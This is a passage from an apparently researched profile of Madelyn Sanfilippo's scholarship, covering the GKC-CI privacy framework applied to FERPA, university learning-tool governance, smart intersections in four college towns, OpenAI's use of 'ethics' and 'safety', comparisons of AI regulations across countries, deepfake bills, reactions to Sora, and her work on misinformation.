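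*Automating Governing Knowledge Commons and Contextual Integrity (GKC-CI) Privacy Policy Annotations* (2023) explains that GKC-CI describes an information flow with eight parameters instead of five. The framework keeps the subject, sender, recipient and information type, but replaces the transmission principle with four elements from Crawford and Ostrom's grammar of rules: the action (aim), whether someone must, may or must not take it (modality), when the rule applies (conditions), and what happens to someone who breaks it (consequence).

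The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), a US federal law from 1974, provides a good example. Universities normally need a student's consent to share records with outsiders, but the law makes an exception for contractors:

| Element | FERPA's rule on contractors |
|---|---|
| Subject | The student |
| Sender | The university |
| Recipient | A contractor that the university has designated a school official |
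| Information type | Student records |
| Aim | To disclose the records without asking for consent |
| Modality | May |
| Conditions | The university directly controls the contractor, which has a "legitimate educational interest" |
| Consequence | The Department of Education can withhold federal funds from the university; if a contractor improperly passes records on, the university must deny it access to student records for at least five years |

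As the last row shows, both sides face a penalty, but only the sender can lose federal funds. A video platform that improperly passes on student records can lose access to the university's records but faces no fine under FERPA. A data protection addendum can add consequences for the recipient.

The table also helps locate the gap that Cohney and colleagues found in the law. They write that FERPA does not specify transmission principles, but this rule does set conditions for the university's disclosure. FERPA lacks specific guidance on what a platform may do with the data it then generates and collects about students. That is a second flow, with the platform as sender, and an analyst would need a second table for it.

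The framework is less useful for judging whether a rule is good. It can show that the contractor risks a ban rather than a fine, but judging that to be too lenient requires some other basis, such as the purposes of education. An analyst must also decide which provisions belong together. The permission and the penalties are in separate parts of FERPA, so someone who coded only the permission would leave the last row empty.

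### Add-ons in learning management systems

Universities run most of their courses through learning management systems such as Canvas, Blackboard and Moodle, where students hand in work and see their grades. Instructors can add tools from other companies, for instance to check essays for plagiarism or watch students during exams. A university's contract with the main platform may not cover these tools. In *Privacy Governance Not Included* (2023), Sanfilippo, Apthorpe, Brehm and Shvartzshnaider asked who decides which tools get access to student data.

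They began with a questionnaire for information technology staff at seven universities, four in the United States and three in Canada. They then collected public documents from 112 institutions, including 14 community colleges and seven historically Black colleges and universities. Finally, they interviewed 25 officials responsible for data governance at 14 US research universities. Each interview lasted between 48 and 94 minutes.

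The documents listed 1,208 different tools, 771 developed by universities and 437 from outside companies. The average university offered 54 tools, and larger universities tended to offer more, with a correlation of 0.86 between the number of students and the number of tools. Eighteen universities published no information about their tools, 17 of them private and one Canadian. The counts don't show how many courses used the tools or what data the tools received.

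Many universities had a review process that instructors could avoid. Two questionnaire respondents explained that a tool for the whole university went through an audit, while an instructor could connect one to a single course without any review. At one university, the finance office ignored free tools, and the legal office stopped checking once it saw an education licence. Reviewers also had little information. One official who had to judge whether products were secure said "all I have are words," because companies would not show their code.

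Officials at 11 of the 14 universities described poor coordination between departments. The other three had some means of coordinating, but one relied on a single employee, who called the arrangement "ridiculous". The University of Michigan had the most developed system. Each department there fills in a common decision form and, after approving a tool, files the form centrally so others can see it. A participant said this had taken years of planning and the support of someone in power.

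The authors also report that poorer institutions relied more on free outside tools and gave students less information about them. They link this to endowment per student, but the accepted manuscript gives no figure for the correlation and still contains a note from one author asking another whether they had data to support it. They also interviewed no one who worked at a community college. The claim is plausible, since building a tool costs money, but the study does not establish it.

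The interviews probably overrepresent people who care about privacy, because participants volunteered after a workshop on data governance. Eighteen of the 25 said that other decision-makers did not share their concerns. Their accounts are therefore useful for understanding how a review can fail, but less reliable for estimating how often that happens.

Sanfilippo and her co-authors recommend that universities treat their experience as a knowledge commons. Universities could share their criteria for approving tools and publish lists of approved tools, so that departments do not repeat the work. They should also give students a way to comment, and attach real penalties to the resulting rules. Some of this was already happening. One learning technology specialist had run a workshop on building local alternatives to commercial tools, and 23 universities attended the first round.

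### Smart intersections in four college towns

Cities have a similar problem when they buy sensors and cameras, but residents cannot avoid the technology as easily as an instructor can choose another app. Sanfilippo, Frischmann and Madison edited *Governing Smart Cities as Knowledge Commons* (2023), a collection of case studies about how cities manage such technology and its data. In the chapter on Philadelphia, Frischmann and Tonkovich distinguish the city's overall plan for smart technology from its management of vacant properties, where different people make decisions and the technology has a different role.

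In the same year, Sanfilippo and Frischmann (2023), in *Slow-governance in smart cities*, compared road crossings near four US universities. All four projects aimed at least partly to make streets safer, but their equipment, timing and reception varied:

| Town | What the project installed | Timing | Public response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton, New Jersey | Warning lights in the road, cameras, a pedestrian-only signal phase, crossings that people can use in any direction | From 2019 | Early concerns, later resolved |
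| College Station, Texas | Traffic sensors, rerouting, signals that adjust to improve traffic flow | From 2016 | Confusion and frustration |
| College Park, Maryland | Adaptive traffic lights, cameras, warning lights in the road | From 2019 | Frustration |
| Madison, Wisconsin | Safety sensors, adaptive lights and signs, warning lights in the road, a pedestrian-only phase, rerouting, sound and touch signals | Planning from 2007, technology from 2021 | High satisfaction |

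The authors gathered 253 documents and 62 news articles published over 15 years, including public records, residents' comments and opinion pieces. They coded these using the GKC framework and compared the towns. They then returned to the scholarly literature for ideas to explain their findings, and recoded the material.

From this they developed "slow governance", a deliberate contrast to Silicon Valley's habit of moving fast and breaking things. Under this approach, a city should work out what problem it has, who will be affected and who will control the data before it buys anything. The paper offers 29 questions to help with this. Some are practical, such as whether the tool is a proven solution and what the alternatives are. Others come from Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's capabilities approach, which judges social arrangements by what people are able to do and be. One of these is how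 a technology shapes what citizens expect. Cities should be able to answer the questions, but no particular answers are required.

Sanfilippo told Route Fifty in *What early adopters get wrong* (2023) that cities have competitive and financial reasons to adopt technology early, even though it may not solve a problem or win residents' support. For example, companies may offer discounts to places that agree to be test sites.

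Madison came closest to the ideal. The city and university spent over a decade collecting residents' views through surveys, town hall meetings and referendums, and gave student government a seat on a committee. They then combined the new crossings with a plan to divert cars when students were walking between classes.

Princeton moved faster, and officials there shared camera footage with the police for uses including automated traffic tickets. Residents had not expected this and found it unacceptable, so the town scaled back the ticketing and set clearer limits on the data. It eventually declared the project a success, with fewer accidents.

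The projects in Texas and Maryland grew out of university research. In College Station, where most people drive, the signals held up cars for pedestrians who often were not there. The researchers had simulated the effects beforehand, but the simulation missed much of what happened on real streets, and the university's transportation institute later switched some features off. In College Park, the crossings protected pedestrians better than expected, but many drivers took detours to avoid them. Sanfilippo and Frischmann suggest that limiting through traffic might have worked as well, without collecting any data. The public data did not include details of accident reductions, although reducing accidents was the main aim.

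Four college towns make a useful comparison because they had similar goals and many students on foot. The cases show that equipment can work as designed and still annoy the people it is meant to help, and that a town can involve residents for years and still complete a project. Other cities can also learn to avoid specific mistakes, such as copying another town's signal timings.

The study cannot show that slow governance caused the better results. Madison already had a tradition of walking, while College Station had a strong driving culture and College Park had heavy commuter traffic. The towns also bought different equipment. Only Madison governed slowly from the start, and Princeton's success is better evidence for listening to complaints and changing course. The study had no common measure of accidents or satisfaction, and Madison's equipment had been in use for only about two years when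 the paper came out.

The documents are also uneven. Sanfilippo and Frischmann could not answer many of their questions about College Station and College Park from public records, and they acknowledge that officials may have considered these matters privately. Sanfilippo had studied in Madison and worked in Princeton, so she may have known more about the two projects that she and Frischmann judged successful. Because they used these four cases to refine their questions, they cannot use the same cases to test whether the questions work. They propose something close to a real test, in which towns would answer the questions before building anything and researchers would follow what happened next.

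## Research and public positions on AI governance and misinformation

Sanfilippo's research on AI mostly examines what companies, legislators and the public write about the technology. All the AI studies on her lab's publication list are co-authored, so the positions in them are not hers alone.

### OpenAI's vocabulary

*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) examines how OpenAI publicly used words such as "ethics", "safety" and "alignment" between December 2015 and July 2025. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims people intend for it. The two lead authors, Melissa Wilfley and Mengting Ai, are doctoral students at Illinois. The team reasoned that while standards for AI are unsettled, a leading developer's choice of words influences which risks get attention and whose expertise counts.

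They collected 424 articles from the news and research sections of OpenAI's website. They also searched 180 publications that OpenAI had written or co-written and kept 30 that contained some form of the word "ethics" for closer reading.

They analysed the texts in three ways. They first grouped related words into 75 concepts, so that "safe", "safely" and "safety" counted as one, and tallied each concept by year. Software then clustered two- and three-word phrases with similar meanings, and the researchers labelled the clusters by hand. Finally, they read the passages that mentioned ethics and recorded where the word appeared and what it was doing there. The yearly counts for the web articles include these:

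| Concept | 2019 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 121 | 24 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| Risk | 19 | 12 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| Alignment | 5 | 4 | 57 | 37 | 40 | 18 |
| Responsible | 8 | 5 | 5 | 50 | 28 | 37 |
| Governance | 1 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 18 | 5 |
| Ethics | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

Only 16 of the 424 web articles (3.8 per cent) contained any form of "ethics", and 11 of those used it once. The article that used it most announced a new chief compliance officer, whose old job title at Uber included the word. OpenAI had tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven of them mentioned ethics in the text. The word was more common in the publications, appearing in 31 of 180 (17.2 per cent), though usually no more than three times each. Some of those uses were incidental, such as the name of the ETHICS dataset.

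Most of the 143 uses of "policy" in OpenAI's 2017 web articles were technical. In reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error, a policy is the rule by which a system chooses its next action. Studying phrases as well as single words kept these uses from being mistaken for an early interest in regulation. By 2023 and 2024, OpenAI was more often writing about usage policies and policy proposals.

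The yearly figures for "ethics" add up to 16, the number of articles that use the word. They should add up to between 21 and 26 if 11 articles use it once and five use it two or three times. The ethics row may therefore count articles, or leave out variants such as "ethical", while the safety row counts every use. Correcting this would barely affect the comparison, because safety words appear 1,688 times over the whole period.

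The conclusion about change over time is weaker. Wilfley and colleagues write that OpenAI came to frame ethics as a matter of safety and alignment and increasingly leaves out ethical vocabulary. But their counts show no mentions of ethics in the web articles before 2019 and a peak in 2024. The counts also don't adjust for how much OpenAI published each year. They support a narrower finding, that OpenAI wrote much more about safety and risk after 2022 and never wrote much about ethics by name.

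Length also matters when comparing articles with publications, since a long paper is more likely than a short post to include a given word at least once. The authors suggest that outside collaborators encourage OpenAI to discuss ethics explicitly, because two of the three publications with the most mentions had outside co-authors. But 13 of the 30 publications they read closely had outside co-authors, so two out of three could easily be chance.

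### From words to conduct

Wilfley and colleagues conclude that they found significant "ethics-washing" at OpenAI, in which a company uses ethics to improve its reputation without letting it constrain decisions. Showing this takes evidence about decisions, because a company can test a product for racial bias without calling the work ethics, or publish ethical principles and ignore them. The researchers partly allow for the first possibility. They looked at words such as "bias", "harm" and "discrimination" and found that OpenAI mostly treated these as technical or reputational matters. They leave comparing the company's statements with its technical practices to later research.

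Their evidence about conduct comes from elsewhere, chiefly Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) and Sam Altman's return as OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023. They treat his return as a sign that a company's internal governance can fail under pressure, and argue that outsiders must therefore hold companies accountable. This argument does not depend on how often OpenAI used the word "ethics".

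The paper also contains the fullest criticism of AI safety language among these works. It argues that talk of safety favours technical and compliance staff over people with other values and expertise, and that a focus on alignment alienates affected communities, civil society and social scientists. Drawing partly on Hao, it adds that OpenAI's executives emphasised catastrophic scenarios while deflecting attention from nearer problems such as lost jobs. It does not argue that the catastrophic risks are unreal.

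One of the publications they studied, the 2019 paper *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, is a partial exception. It mentions ethics 11 times, the second-highest count in the set, and its title calls for one of the groups they describe as excluded. The study also covers only OpenAI, so it cannot show whether the company avoids the word more than its competitors do.

### AI rules in 64 countries

Governments are the obvious outside bodies to hold companies accountable, but companies can influence them. *Critically Comparing Global AI Regulations* (Silva, Kilhoffer and colleagues, 2025, with Sanfilippo as fourth author) looked for this influence in regulatory documents from 64 countries, the European Union and the African Union. It examined how proposals changed over time, how similar they were, how much hedging they contained and whose interests they reflected.

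The paper reports regulatory capture in North and South America, where industry had shaped the rules to suit itself, and "decolonial dissent" in Africa against an emerging global consensus. It also reports similarities in wording and substance across countries.

Eryclis Silva, the lead author, had described the method in a shorter solo paper, *Decoding Global AI Governance* (2024). *Decoding Global AI Governance* reports on 1,065 documents, including national strategies, proposed bills and enacted laws. It covers the same number of countries and reaches the same conclusions about Africa and the Americas, so it probably draws on the same collection.

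Silva used GKC-CI to sort statements in the documents into strategies, norms and rules, of which only rules carry a penalty:

| Type of document | Strategies | Norms | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| National strategies ("soft law") | 71% | 26% | 3% |
| Regulatory frameworks ("hard law") | 39% | 47% | 14% |

Even in hard law, only about one statement in seven had a penalty attached. This may understate how much of the law is enforceable, because legislators often put penalties in a separate part of an act, as they did in FERPA. Silva also scored the documents for tentative language and found more in hard law (0.56) than in soft law (0.31), which the paper treats as a sign of unclear enforcement. The higher score may also reflect the many conditions and exceptions in legal drafting, which can sound tentative even when they make a duty more precise.

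To compare documents, Silva used cosine similarity. Software represents each document as a list of numbers, for example the weight of each word in it, and then compares two lists, a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

With word weights, the score is 1 if two documents use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they have no words in common. Dividing by the lengths of the lists keeps a long law from looking different from a short one just because it has more words.

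The European Union's documents scored 88 per cent against Singapore's, 87 per cent against Canada's and the African Union's, 85 per cent against China's, 81 per cent against the United States' and 74 per cent against Australia's. Silva attributes the high scores to European influence, noting that many countries adopted provisions of the EU's AI Act before it formally passed.

The scores alone cannot show influence, because the measure gives the same result whether Canada is compared with the EU or the EU with Canada. According to Silva, national strategies often follow the AI principles of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. A common source could make two strategies similar without either government copying the other. The measure can also miss disagreement, because a law that permits police to use facial recognition would share most of its vocabulary with a law that forbids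 it.

This last point might explain how African governments could dissent from a global consensus while the African Union's documents closely resemble the EU's. They may be writing about the same topics in similar terms but taking different positions. It is hard to judge that from this collection, however, because it includes only documents in English, Spanish and Portuguese, and many African countries publish laws in French or Arabic.

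*Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a separate attempt to classify AI laws, points out that "AI regulation" is a loose term. The term can refer to either a government's plan to fund research or a statute that bans a product. Silva separates strategies from laws when counting penalties, but gives only one similarity score for each pair of governments.

### State bills on deepfakes

Sanfilippo has also studied laws on deepfakes, which are realistic images, video or audio, made or altered with AI, of things that did not happen. *The Current Landscape of Deepfake Legislation in the United States* (Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo, 2025) analysed 319 state bills proposed between 2019 and 2024. California, Texas and Virginia passed the first laws in 2019, and 48 states had introduced or passed at least one bill by the end of the period.

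Most of the bills concerned political or sexually explicit material. The authors call the approach fragmented and want a stronger framework. The 319 bills were proposals, many of which may never have become law, so the count is a better measure of legislators' interest than of protection. Ballotpedia's *State Deepfake Laws Hit Record Pace* (2025) counted 64 new deepfake laws between January and late July 2025.

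### Reactions to the first Sora videos

Some of the same fears about faked video appeared when OpenAI announced Sora, a model that makes videos from written descriptions. *Sora is Incredible and Scary* (Zhou, Choudhry and colleagues, 2024) analysed 292 comments under four posts on X, formerly Twitter. *Information Research* published the study in 2025, but the posts date from 15 February to 8 March 2024, when OpenAI had released only sample videos, so people were reacting to a model they could not try.

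Two of the posts showed Sora's videos, and a third compared them with pictures from the image generator Midjourney. The fourth was by an artist who complained that Midjourney had copied her work, so its 21 comments were not mainly about Sora. The researchers read the comments and grouped them into themes.

Commenters disagreed about almost everything, including the videos' quality. Some found the videos astonishingly realistic, while others noticed that a walking woman's legs kept switching sides. Optimists expected ordinary people to make films without Hollywood's money, but artists expected to lose work to a system they thought had been trained on stolen art.

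People also worried about fabricated court evidence, pornography, election propaganda, electricity use and OpenAI's secrecy. Several doubted that a profit-seeking company would take its own safety promises seriously. Others compared the alarm to past fears about early cinema or the arrival of cars.

Zhou and colleagues write that most people favoured strict regulation and education about AI, but they do not report how many comments supported each view. Such a count would be hard to interpret because of how they selected the comments. They kept 139 of the roughly 9,900 comments on OpenAI's own post, leaving out short ones such as "this is great". This was reasonable for finding arguments, but it probably removed a lot of simple enthusiasm. They do not claim that their findings generalise. They also observe that people wrote less about Sora's features than about AI's effects on society, so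 the comments are more useful as a record of attitudes to generative AI in early 2024 than as a review of the product.

The paper makes four policy recommendations:

- Developers should put watermarks in AI-generated material, so that the burden of labelling does not fall on users.
- Governments should apply existing laws on discrimination, obscenity and child protection to AI.
- AI systems should meet accessibility standards.
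- Regulators should work flexibly and test what they do.

Some commenters had already objected to the first idea. "People would just remove the watermarks or crop the videos," one wrote. The paper argues that placing the duty on developers makes enforcement easier. This is true of companies a regulator can reach, but it does not help once someone has removed the mark, or when the video comes from a developer who ignores the law.

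The commenters who feared that safety restrictions would make Sora unusable were complaining about limits on what they could create. The accessibility proposal is supposed to reassure them, but software that more people can operate might still block the videos these commenters want to make.

### Comments to federal agencies

In 2023 Zak Kilhoffer, Anita Nikolich, Sanfilippo and Kyrie Zhou responded to a request for comments on AI accountability from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the US Department of Commerce. They asked for federal rules against discrimination and for audits of AI systems, both adapted to the context in which a system is used. They also wanted ways to enforce accountability and to prevent and remedy harm.

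The emphasis on context is consistent with her privacy research. For example, a hiring tool and a medical tool might run on the same model, but an auditor would need to check whether the first treats applicants fairly and whether the second misses illness in some groups of patients. Using one test for both would be cheaper and make the results easier to compare, but it could overlook the failures that matter most in each setting. General-purpose models are harder to audit this way because people use them in thousands of settings, many of which their developers did not foresee.

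In 2024, Sanfilippo, Rajesh and colleagues responded to draft federal guidance in *Commentary on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. Dual-use foundation models are general-purpose AI models that people could also use to cause serious harm. The comment was probably meant for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose US AI Safety Institute had issued a draft with a matching title. The Governance Lab's *Publications* lists it as a submission to NTIA, another Commerce Department agency, but Sanfilippo's former employer, Princeton CITP (2024), addressed its own comments on that draft to NIST. The institute issued a second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), in January 2025 for another round of comments.

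The US AISI guidance covered deliberate misuse of AI. MIRI, a research institute concerned with advanced AI, pointed out in its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) that accidents and misaligned systems would need separate guidance. No title on the list from Sanfilippo's lab concerns loss of human control over AI.

Sanfilippo and 13 co-authors submitted a comment on copyright and AI in 2023. In 2025, she was the first of seven authors on a comment to NTIA about ethical guidelines for research using pervasive data, meaning data about people collected through digital services.

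### Misinformation and opinion articles

In her work on misinformation, Sanfilippo focuses more on communities than on government. She and Melissa Ocepek, a colleague at Illinois, produced *Governing Misinformation in Everyday Knowledge Commons*, which Cambridge University Press published in 2025. They argue that misinformation is not always harmful and that both communities and platforms govern it.

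A surprise party, for instance, depends on misleading the guest, and nobody would want a platform to prevent it. False advice about which mushrooms are safe to eat is dangerous, but members of a foraging group may correct it long before a moderator at a large company sees it, because they know more about mushrooms and know which members to trust. The GKC framework is well suited to studying such groups.

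As with privacy, a fair procedure can produce a bad rule. A group that rejects vaccines might have clear norms, active members and broad agreement about who is trustworthy, and use all of these to keep accurate information out. Its falsehoods can also hurt people who never joined. Studying how the group governs itself would help explain why the falsehoods last, but deciding whether anyone should intervene requires evidence about the harm.

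She also writes for general readers. Visible Magazine describes her as a Public Voices Fellow of The OpEd Project, which trains people to write opinion articles. In 2024 she published advice in *The Fulcrum* on correcting false information online and in *The Hill* on resisting election misinformation, according to iSchool at Illinois' *In the Media*. In both pieces, as in the book, ordinary people have a role in dealing with misinformation.

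In February 2025 she and Ocepek wrote "Moving Fast and Breaking Things Doesn't Work in Government" for *The Hill*. She and Frischmann had criticised the same Silicon Valley habit in their study of smart intersections. She wrote her early 2026 articles alone. "Meta Undermining Trust but Verify through Paid Links" appeared in *The Fulcrum* on 3 January, and "The Revolution Should Not Be Surveilled" appeared in *The Hill* on 10 February, nine years after the protests whose Facebook groups she and Strandburg had studied.
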